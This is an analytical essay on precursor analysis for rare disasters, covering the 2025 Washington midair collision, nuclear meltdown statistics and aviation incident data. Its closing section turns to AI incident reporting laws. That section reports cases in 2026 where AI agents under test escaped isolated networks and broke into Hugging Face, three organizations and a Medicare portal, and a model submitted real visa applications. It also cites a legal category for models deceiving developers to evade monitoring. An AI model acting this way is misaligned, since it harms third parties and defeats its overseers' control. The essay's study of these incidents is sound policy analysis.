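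This estimate ignores last-moment avoidance. If pilots or controllers would have prevented nine out of ten of those collisions, the estimate becomes one collision in about 90 years. The middle curve in the earlier table, based on a different set of radar data, gave one in 50 years.

Even the lower estimate would have been a reason to act. Figuet and colleagues note that there is no formal target for collisions near airports, but suggest 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per takeoff or landing as a convenient one. Without avoidance, the estimate for the airliners alone is 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, or 26 times that target. If crews and controllers had prevented nine out of ten collisions, it would still be more than twice the target. They would have had to prevent about 25 out of 26 to meet it.

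Other recordings pointed to the specific weakness. In the 13 months before the accident, 523 helicopter flights used the northern segment of Route 4, where the collision later happened, and 260 of them exceeded the altitude limit at least once. About 7 percent of landings toward the north used runway 33. An analyst could have used both figures in an event tree for the route, which had at most 75 feet of clearance.

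### Why 1 in 85 is a poor estimate

Dividing the one collision by the 85 close encounters gives each encounter about a 1 in 85 chance of becoming a collision, but as with the single accident at Three Mile Island, the 95% interval is very wide, from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 3,400. It includes both the 1 in 230 estimated above and the 1 in 2,300 that results if avoidance prevents nine collisions out of ten.

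People also calculate this ratio only because the accident happened. A day earlier, the same division would have given zero. Nobody has a reason to do it for airports that had similar encounters but no collision, so people calculate the ratio only for airports that were unlucky.

The denominator is also arbitrary. Using the 210 encounters within 600 feet gives 1 in 210, and using all 15,214 encounters gives 1 in 15,214. The count also stops in December 2024, a month before the collision. If close encounters had occurred at the same rate since 2011, there would have been about 370 of them, still with one collision. The estimate made beforehand also rests on weak assumptions, but an analyst can state them, change them and see how the answer changes.

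### Why distance is an unreliable measure of risk

A near miss at the same place in 2013 illustrates the problem. *FlightGlobal's E170’s near-collision with UH-1N foreshadowed fatal Washington accident (2026)* describes how an Embraer 170 circling to land on runway 33 converged with a military helicopter on Route 4 while both were at 400 feet. The jet's captain turned hard right, and the aircraft missed each other by 0.18 nautical miles, or about 1,100 feet. The FAA rated the event "critical".

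In April 2024, an airliner crew flew over a helicopter that their equipment showed about 300 feet below them. They adjusted their descent and landed normally. The aircraft came several times closer than those in 2013, but a collision was much more likely in 2013, when the aircraft were at the same height and only a hard turn kept them apart.

Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which first issues a traffic advisory warning the crew that another aircraft is near, then a resolution advisory telling them to climb or descend. Because resolution advisories would often go off during normal landings, the system suppresses them below 900 feet while an aircraft is descending. The crew of Flight 5342 heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision but received no resolution advisory, and they were trained not to maneuver on a traffic advisory alone. Two aircraft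 500 feet apart are therefore in much more danger at 300 feet above the ground than at 30,000 feet, where the system would issue a resolution advisory.

The controller's alarm sounded about 26 seconds before impact, which was probably too late, based on figures that Kallinen and colleagues collected. Even with no delay in noticing the problem, an average message and reply followed by the quickest possible maneuver take about 28 seconds.

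Avoidance also distorts any curve fitted to distances. If neither crew nor controller was aware of the danger in 5 percent of the 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, about 200 misses would be a matter of chance. About 50 of these would fall within 500 feet, where they would be hard to pick out among the 348 encounters, and the group would produce about 0.5 collisions. The middle curve predicted only 0.1 because it mainly describes the other 95 percent of encounters, in which someone was keeping the aircraft apart. Nearly all the collision risk would come from the 200 or so chance misses, which cannot be identified from distance alone.

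Attempts to avoid a collision can sometimes cause one. The literature review in *AI-Driven Modeling of Near-Mid-Air Collisions Using Machine Learning and Natural Language Processing* (2026) cites simulations in which TCAS instructions led to collisions when several aircraft were close together. A distance-based model has to include avoidance responses explicitly, as the model by Kallinen and colleagues does for controllers.

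### Why the data did not lead to action

The FAA had several systems that recorded encounters between aircraft, but it did not routinely compile the distances that two of those systems measured. "The data was there. The data was in their own systems," NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said of the agency, as KIOS reported. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation to the board, adds that there was no standard definition of a close encounter. Early and later estimates of how many had occurred near the airport conflicted.

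Airlines and the FAA did follow one indicator, TCAS resolution advisories, but it made the airport look safer than average. The airport had 13.9 advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and ranked 114th of 257 airports. But TCAS suppressed these advisories at the heights where jets crossed Route 4. It still issued traffic advisories lower down, and from 2021 to 2024 airliners near the airport recorded 5,328 of them triggered by helicopters. About half of the commercial aircraft using the airport were not set up to save traffic advisories for analysis. PSA required its pilots to report resolution advisories but not traffic advisories.

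The Army had even less information. It had no program for monitoring flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know how often they flew too high. Its near-miss database contained no events near the airport, even though airline pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls there for years. Price notes that helicopter operators were not told when their aircraft had set off a TCAS advisory. Ryan (2026) reports in *Army Report IDs Failures in DCA Midair Collision* that the Army's own investigation also found gaps in its safety oversight.

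People who already understood the danger could not get the route changed, so better data would not have been enough. Controllers at the airport formed a working group on helicopters in response to the 2013 near miss, but the FAA did not adopt the group's proposals for making Route 4 safer. According to KIOS, the FAA was supposed to review helicopter routes every year but produced no evidence that it had done so recently. Price lists fear of retaliation for raising safety problems among the findings about the FAA's air traffic organization.

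In 2022, that organization had begun a process for studying groups of risky encounters and the barriers that had failed. It stopped the process after three months to revise it, and had still set no date for using it nationwide when the NTSB issued its report. The board included the FAA's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and the available data in the probable cause, Skores reported for CNN.

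### What the FAA has changed

The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport immediately after the accident. In March 2025 it removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport and banned the use of runway 33 during the few helicopter operations it still allowed nearby. It later removed Routes 4 and 6 from the charts. It has also reduced hourly arrivals, required helicopters to broadcast their positions and added staff to the control tower, according to FOX 5 DC's *DC plane crash caused by improper training, safety measures* (2026).

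Removing the route eliminates the conflict whether or not anyone gets better at interpreting the data. The FAA has moved more slowly on analysis. In April 2025 it published a study of helicopter routes around the country, using radar tracks, TCAS events and near-collision reports, but left out Reagan National for a separate review. As of January 2026, the NTSB did not know of that review being completed. The FAA finished an audit of all American helicopter charts in November 2025 and planned to complete the resulting updates by October 29, 2026.

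Homendy later told a Senate hearing that the FAA was starting to evaluate its data but still had no simple definition of a close call, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year’s DCA crash*. Without one, the agency cannot compare airports or tell whether encounters are becoming more common.

On August 4, 2026, a departing Embraer 170 and Marine One, the president's helicopter, lost separation about two miles north of the airport. The FAA first estimated the lateral distance between them at 0.82 miles, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026). Before the collision, an encounter at that distance could have appeared only in the widest count, which included 390 encounters a month and which nobody was examining. In November 2026, the National Academies warned of continuing risks at the airport and called for stronger oversight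 and a full assessment of how much traffic it can handle (Ryan, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*, 2026).

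## Checking precursor estimates against real accidents

The 2025 collision in Washington gave analysts one accident to compare with years of encounter data. Nuclear power has had several core-damage accidents, so it offers a somewhat better test of probability estimates for rare disasters.

### How often reactor cores have melted

Civil reactors have run for around 20,000 reactor-years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. About the present fleet, GRS, a German nuclear safety organization, reports 415 operating reactors. The number of accidents is harder to establish because the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps no comprehensive list of them. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts only commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted. It lists two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and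 1980), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and the three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011).

American plants had accumulated 432 reactor-years by the end of 1979. About 100 reactors have run in most years since then, and the World Nuclear Association's *United States* page lists 94 today, so the total is now roughly 5,000 reactor-years.

| Record | Accidents | Rate per 1,000 reactor-years | 95% interval |
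|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 0.20 | 0.005 to 1.1 |
| World, Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.65 |
| World, Fukushima as three | 8 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.79 |

Raju prefers to count Fukushima as three meltdowns, because all three reactors contribute to the reactor-years in the denominator. This is correct for the rate, but it makes the uncertainty interval too narrow, because the calculation treats all eight meltdowns as independent even though one tsunami caused three of them. Allowing for this raises the random error from about 35% to 47%, which is larger than the 41% from counting Fukushima once, for a total of six accidents.

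The definition of an accident matters more. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, used a list with four more accidents from 1959 to 1967, some of them at experimental reactors. If Fukushima counts as one accident, this brings the world total to ten, or 0.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. Three of the four additions were American, so the US count would rise from one to four.

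### Comparing the estimates with the record

The next table gives estimates of core damage frequency in the same unit. The 1990 and mid-2000s figures come from Escobar Rangel and Lévêque. The last row comes from Raju, who cites the manufacturer's figure for a new design.

| Estimate | Per 1,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| WASH-1400 (1975) | 0.05 |
| NRC study of five plants (1990) | 0.09 |
| Average of US plant models, mid-2000s | 0.02 |
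| US precursors, 1969–1979 | 2.3 |
| US precursors, 1980–1981 | 0.16 |
| US precursors, 2015–2024 | at most 0.003 |
| Westinghouse AP1000 | 0.0005 |

Sattison gives the two earlier precursor figures. Since 1979, American reactors have run for about 4,600 reactor-years without another meltdown. At the 1970s estimate of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, they would have had about ten, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 40,000. Either that estimate was too high or plants became much safer afterwards, and the accident record isn't enough to tell which. The chance of no accident over the same period would be about 50 percent at the 1980–1981 rate and 91 percent at the plant models' rate, so the record is consistent with both, even though they differ by a factor of eight.

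Adding up past scores tests the estimates more directly. The NRC's list of 57 significant precursors leaves out Three Mile Island, so the accident does not count toward its own prediction. The eight highest scores add up to 0.87, and the other 49 are each between 0.001 and 0.02. The total is therefore between 0.9 and 1.9 expected accidents, compared with one actual accident, Three Mile Island.

The agreement between the scores and the accident record is encouraging but imprecise. One observed accident is consistent with a true expectation anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6, so if the scores add up to about 1, they could on average be too low by a factor of five or too high by a factor of 40. The analysts also knew about Three Mile Island when they scored the earlier events.

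The industry's recalculation does worse on this test. Excluding Three Mile Island, INPO's scores for 1969 to 1979 imply only 0.06 expected accidents, or about a 5 percent chance of at least one. The test is unfair to INPO's figures, however, because they allowed for later repairs.

### Whether foreign accidents count

The worldwide accident record is harder to reconcile with the plant models. At the models' rate of 0.02 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents worldwide would be 0.4, and the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 250,000.

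Defenders of the models reply that the American average describes American plants of the mid-2000s. Chernobyl and both Saint-Laurent reactors used graphite to slow neutrons, unlike any US plant today, and Greifswald's reactor was a Soviet design that had barely entered service. That leaves Three Mile Island and Fukushima, whose reactors were of the two types now used in the US.

Two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be a rate of 0.1 per 1,000, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.36. The models' 0.02 falls just inside that interval. The true rate for such plants must be somewhat higher, since they account for only part of the 20,000 reactor-years. The reply removes most of the contradiction, but only by discarding most of the evidence. It was also made after the accidents, and anyone who excludes accidents after learning their causes can lower almost any observed rate.

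Raju goes further and applies the accident record to new reactors. Officials in India had estimated the core damage frequency of two Russian-designed reactors at 1 in 10 million per year. He calculated that the record rules out a rate that low with near certainty, even if Fukushima is counted as one accident. Allowing for steady safety improvements or regional differences did not make the figure consistent with the record. But theSAME calculation covers only the reactors that produced the record, and none of the accidents involved the new designs. Applying the result to them requires assuming that they share at least some of the older reactors' risk. Supporters of the low estimates have no better evidence from operating experience. Showing that the AP1000's rate is below the manufacturer's estimate of 5 in 10 million per year would take about 6 million reactor-years of operation without an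 accident.

### Three statistical studies

Researchers who work from the accident record also disagree with each other. In *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, Ha-Duong and Journé (2014) used the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7. Only Chernobyl and Fukushima have reached level 7. They found a 14 percent chance of a level 7 accident somewhere in the world in five randomly chosen years, and a 67 percent chance of at least one accident of level 4 or above. The 14 percent figure amounts to about one level 7 accident every 33 years, assuming that a year in the 1960s is as good a guide as a recent one.

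Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) tested that kind of assumption by comparing four models in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*. In the 2012 version, they reported these rates per 1,000 reactor-years, counting Fukushima as one accident.

| Model | Rate in 2010 | Rate in 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.62 | 0.67 | up 8% |
| Constant rate, starting from the NRC's 1990 study | 0.41 | 0.44 | up 8% |
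| Steady downward trend | 0.010 | 0.032 | 3.3 times as high |
| Recent years count most | 0.044 | 1.95 | 44 times as high |

The researchers prefer the last model, in which a year's data keep 13 percent of their weight after a decade. They argue that plants change slowly and that a new accident reveals weaknesses other plants may share. That is a good reason to take Fukushima seriously, but the world's reactors did not become 44 times as dangerous in March 2011. The paper's abstract puts the increase at tenfold. The four estimates for 2011 use the same accidents but differ by a factor of about 60.

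Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, measured accidents by cost instead of core damage. They collected 175 accidents and incidents from across the nuclear industry, including mines and fuel factories. Events costing more than $20 million now happen about once a year worldwide, and their frequency per reactor has fallen since the 1970s. But Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173. Among events since 1980, those costing ten times as much are only three or four times as rare. They estimate a 50 percent chance of an accident as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, not counting any safety improvements since Fukushima. In an earlier draft (2015), they estimated 50 years.

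The draft also gives a reason for caution about extrapolating from small events to large ones. The four largest releases of radioactivity were far bigger than a curve fitted to the smaller releases would predict. Wheatley and colleagues call these outliers "dragon-kings" and suggest that beyond a certain point an accident runs out of control. The evidence is thin, since the analysis covered only 15 events, including those four, and a statistical test only narrowly favored treating the four as a separate group. If they are right, a curve that fits minor accidents well would still underestimate disasters.

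The draft also reports the risk modelers' reply that the method is sound, but most plant studies cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant. A low estimate from such a study excludes the risk of other kinds of accidents, and Fukushima is the clearest example.

### Fukushima and the flood at Blayais

The tsunami of March 11, 2011 disabled 12 of Fukushima Daiichi's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju supposes that each generator has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would then be about 1 in 100 billion.

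Suppose a wave high enough to flood a plant's generators arrives on average once in 1,000 years. The probability of losing the generators together is then at least 1 in 1,000 per year, however reliable each one is. If a plant model gives a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year but leaves out this wave, and the wave always leads to core damage, the model omits about 99 percent of the plant's risk. Better data on pumps and generators would not reveal the error.

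A precursor program that uses the same model misses the same risks. It would give a failed generator test a low score, and a thousand more tests would seem to confirm that score. The American program had this weakness in assessing earthquake risk for much of its history.

According to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, evidence that waves higher than 10 meters had previously hit the Fukushima area emerged in the 1980s, after the plant was built, but neither the operator nor the regulator acted on it. They failed in judgment as well as imagination, so a longer list of scenarios would not have been enough.

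A flood in France had already shown how water could defeat several barriers at once. On the night of December 27, 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dikes at the Blayais plant. The water flooded rooms at two of the four reactors and disabled emergency cooling pumps, and the storm disrupted the plant's outside power. Diesel generators started, other cooling equipment kept working, and no fuel was damaged. France then reassessed flood protection at its other nuclear plants.

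Blayais was a precursor in the ordinary sense, but the American program scores only events at American plants, so its counts and index leave out the flood. That scope is reasonable for measuring the performance of one country's plants but poor for finding missing scenarios, because a flood that surprises engineers in one country may be just as possible in another. The important fact about Blayais was that the same water had reached all the failed pumps, and learning from it did not require a score. An analyst who knew only that some pumps had failed might have treated them as separate faults.

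### Incidents and accidents in aviation

Aviation has many more incidents, which should make it easier to check whether they predict accidents. Oster and Zorn (1989), in *Incident Data and Aviation Safety*, compared several American incident counts with the number of mid-air collisions in the same years. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. The last column of the table gives the correlation needed for statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level with so few years of data.

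| Incidents | Years of data | Correlation with collisions | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller errors near airports | 8 | −0.03 | 0.71 |
| Controller errors en route | 4 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Near collisions reported to NASA | 7 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Near collisions reported to the FAA | 5 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Those that the FAA rated critical | 5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Pilot errors that caused a loss of separation | 3 | 0.94 | above 0.99 |

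None of the correlations is significant. Some of the counts mainly reflected changes in reporting. Recorded controller errors rose from 723 in 1983 to 1,888 in 1984, largely because a computer program that controllers called the "snitch patch" began logging violations automatically. Near-collision reports to the FAA more than doubled from 1983 to 1987, while those to NASA fell after 1984.

Grading the reports may have made them a better guide to the number of collisions. The count of critical near collisions, in which only chance had kept the aircraft apart, followed the number of collisions more closely than the count of all reported near collisions did. Five years are too few to be sure, but the result fits the assumption behind precursor programs that events differ greatly in how close they came to an accident.

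Oster and Zorn also point out that the relationship between incidents and accidents should change as aviation gets safer. Some measures prevent incidents, and others, such as collision-avoidance systems, stop incidents from becoming accidents. If a warning system halves the chance that a near collision becomes a collision, accidents will fall even if the number of near collisions stays the same. An old ratio of incidents to accidents would then overestimate the danger.

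Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, compared airlines instead of years. Among large American carriers in the 1990s, those with more nonfatal incidents did not have a higher risk of passenger deaths, and the correlation was slightly negative.

This result is stronger evidence against ranking airlines by counting incidents than against scoring incidents by severity. An airline with a good reporting culture may record more incidents than a careless one, and a count gives a burst tire the same weight as a near collision. Fatal crashes are also so rare that an airline's death rate over a few years depends mostly on luck. If ten equally safe airlines each had an expected 0.5 fatal crashes over the period, about six would have none and the rest would look dangerous.

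### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that minor incidents predict disasters is older than either program. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers drew the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the events at the bottom would reduce major injuries in proportion.

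Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, challenged this in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). He noted that Heinrich's original records no longer exist, so nobody can check the ratio, and that serious injuries at work had fallen more slowly than minor ones. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery is a common counterexample. It killed 15 workers after a tower overfilled with flammable liquid. Preventing falls and cut hands would not have stopped this. Injury rates at the site had been improving, and an independent panel concluded that BP had mistaken low injury rates for evidence that the refinery's processes were safe.

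The triangle has some support where the minor and major events are of the same kind. In *Accident Versus Near Miss Causation*, Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) sorted the causes of British railway events into 21 types. Only three differed significantly in frequency between near misses, events with damage, and events with injuries or deaths. However, similar causes do not imply a fixed ratio of minor to major events, and the study covered only one industry.

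Precursor analysis relies on a weaker assumption than Heinrich's claim, because it scores each event separately instead of assuming one ratio for all of them. A worker's cut hand scores zero because it can't lead to core damage. But the method still assumes that disasters develop through events that people can observe beforehand. A wave that floods 12 generators within minutes may have no useful precursor at that plant.

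### When a near miss reassures people

People may discount even a correct precursor analysis because the event ended safely. In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants judged the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure through luck. They rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the failed one, although the lucky and failed managers had made the same decisions.

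In another experiment, participants operating an imaginary Mars rover decided whether to drive on when a dust storm was likely. They knew the probability that a severe storm would damage the rover. Those who also learned that earlier missions had come through such storms unharmed were more willing to drive.

Surviving a hazard can be evidence that a barrier is strong, but participants in the rover experiment already had the probability, so the earlier escapes should not have changed their decision. The researchers suggested that a near miss makes the same stated risk feel smaller. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) later found that the effect depends on how the near miss is described. People became more cautious when the description vividly showed that a disaster had almost happened.

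NASA had made a similar mistake with the space shuttle *Columbia*. On January 16, 2003, insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), foam had been coming off tanks since the first shuttle flight, and managers gradually came to see it as a maintenance problem instead of a threat to the crew. The Board identified six earlier flights that had lost foam from the same ramp near the front of the tank. NASA kept flying after the most recent of these, in October 2002, when the foam dented a ring on one of the booster rockets.

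Six safe flights were poor evidence that losing foam from the ramp was safe. Even if each loss had a 39 percent chance of destroying the shuttle, all six flights would have ended safely about 5 percent of the time. A precursor analyst would have asked where else the foam could have hit and what the wing could withstand. After the accident, engineers fired foam at a wing panel and made a large hole in it, a test they could have done before the launch.

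### How large an error could go unnoticed

Suppose the true meltdown rate is 0.1 per 1,000 reactor-years, five times the American plant models' average of 0.02. The table gives the chance of seeing no meltdown at each rate.

| Experience | No meltdown if the rate is 0.02 | No meltdown if the rate is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Present US fleet, 10 years | 98% | 91% |
| Present US fleet, 50 years | 91% | 62% |
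| Present world fleet, 50 years | 66% | 13% |

After 50 accident-free years in the United States, an analyst would still have little reason to prefer the correct rate to the wrong one. At the higher rate, the present US fleet would have to run for about 320 years to have a 95 percent chance of at least one meltdown.

The world's reactors have historically melted down at least five times as often as the 0.02 per 1,000 reactor-years that American models estimate. The rate at American plants since 1979 has very probably been below 0.65, but that ceiling is more than 30 times the models' figure, which makes the figure hard to check. The precursor total for 2015 to 2024 is even harder to check, because ten years without a meltdown would also fit a rate 1,000 times as high.

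## What AI incident reporting now collects

A precursor program needs reports of events that ended safely. Governments have recently begun to require incident reports from the companies that build AI, but most of these rules apply only after someone has been harmed. In December 2026, California's law and the EU's rules for the most advanced models were in force, and laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect in January 2027.

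### The state laws

The three state laws cover companies that train "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These companies must report every "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
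- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior do not count.

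Only the last of these can happen without harm. If someone stole a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the theft would not be reportable under the first definition. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 injured nobody, so a nuclear rule written this way would not have required anyone to report it.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same four definitions almost word for word. An earlier New York State Senate bill defined safety incidents more broadly, as several kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which is close to the definition of a precursor. New York's governor signed the narrower version in March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), this version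 brought some key definitions into line with California's.

Companies have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in the other two states. All three states also require a company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. In each state, the reporting period begins when the company learns, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened, so a report can be on time even if nobody noticed the incident for a year.

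The reports can be brief. California's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A nuclear operator's report must also list what was already out of service and which barriers remained. California's four items would not give an analyst enough information to place an AI incident on an event tree unless the company volunteered more.

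The public will see very little of this material because all three states exempt the reports from public records requests. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government, but CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. Each state will produce a yearly report of anonymized, combined information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. With only a few incidents a year, combining them may remove most of what an outside analyst could learn.

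### The European rules

The EU has separate duties for AI models and for the systems that companies build with them. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report any serious incident, which it describes as an incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* lists these harms as death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

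This definition is much broader than the American ones, since a single injury or a case of unlawful discrimination may be enough, but it still requires harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) described the reports as an early warning system that would help authorities spot harmful patterns. The reports could help authorities anticipate a large disaster if smaller harms came first, but they would not cover a dangerous fault that had not yet hurt anyone.

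The deadlines run from 2 to 15 days depending on the incident's severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker, and reports go to national authorities. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then.

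The Act's rules for general-purpose models matter more for the events of 2026. Since August 2025, companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

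| Law | In force | Deadline | Who receives the report | What becomes public | Must a company report an event without harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymized summary | Only if the model deceived its developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly anonymized summary | Same as California |
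| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Yearly anonymized summary | Same as California |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since August 2025 | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | No routine publication | Generally not |
| EU, high-risk systems | Largely postponed | 2 to 15 days | National authorities | No routine publication | No |

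The Illinois date comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Safety frameworks and audits in Illinois begin only in 2028, but the state's act gives no separate starting date for incident reports.

### Four incidents in 2026

**Hugging Face.** In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models, working as agents that could use a computer without a person directing each step, escaped an isolated test network and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

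Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI, whose agents had caused the incident, did not connect the attack to its own test until July 20, a week after it ended, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. KQED attributes this partly to the law's exception for tests, but that exception covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The law's definition of a reportable incident may have mattered more, because breaking out of a network is not necessarily deception and nobody was reported hurt.

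The EU's rules were broader. OpenAI notified EU authorities, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An intrusion into another company's systems is easier to classify as serious harm than an escape that ends before the agents reach anyone, though the difference between the two may be luck.

**Anthropic's three breaches.** On July 30 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured security tests. The tests dated back to April, so disclosure took up to three or four months (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The timing suggests that the attack on Hugging Face prompted the search that found the breaches. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*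 (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. California's law probably did not require a report, since no injuries were known. EU law may have required one, depending on how serious the harm was.

In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government was not told until September. None of the AI laws in the table clearly required a report. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the delay between August and September, because it would not have started running until August.

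Anthropic itself disclosed in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill out a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. This was a near miss in the ordinary sense, and no law in the table clearly covered it.

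| Event | When it happened | Who noticed | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | July 16, from Hugging Face |
| Three organizations | From April | Anthropic, apparently after a search | July 30 |
| Medicare portal | June | OpenAI knew by August | September |
| Visa forms | May and August | Anthropic | October |

After the visa incident, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately as a national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios story, found no mention of how the government would check compliance or punish a company that did not report. According to Hoefer, the task force then put a senior defense official in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents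 during training.

At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). A federal process could eventually replace some of the state reports, because all three state laws let a company comply by following a state-approved federal standard that is at least about as strict as the state law.

### Voluntary and press-based records

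The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, collects public reports of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so. Anyone can submit a case, and editors group the articles about it into one entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find such events in the news. The OECD separates "incidents", which caused harm, from "hazards", which could plausibly have led to it. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* describes an effort to align the EU's reports with the OECD's work.

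Both records accept near misses, so they are broader than most of the laws, but they contain only what somebody made public. In July, they would have included only one or two of the four incidents, because the Medicare and visa cases were not yet public. Their counts also depend on how much journalists write about AI, just as counts of pilots' reports depend on how willing pilots are to file them.

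Companies that disclose more incidents also look worse. KQED found in the summer that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Their models may have been harder to contain, or the two companies may have monitored them more closely or been more open about what they found. A database of published incidents cannot distinguish between these explanations.

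Companies also exchange some information privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorized access to models and dangerous capabilities among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement could help one developer warn the others, which airlines had no way to do before the crash of TWA Flight 514. But the institute found it unclear how the agreement is used, and outsiders cannot count events that companies share only with each other.

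All the state laws also leave out the models Matias and Zhang point to, which anyone can download and run. Many of these are too small to count as frontier models. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer may not be watching when a stranger runs a downloaded model, so if only developers had to report, most incidents of this kind would go unreported even if the laws covered these models.

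### Why the reports do not give a rate

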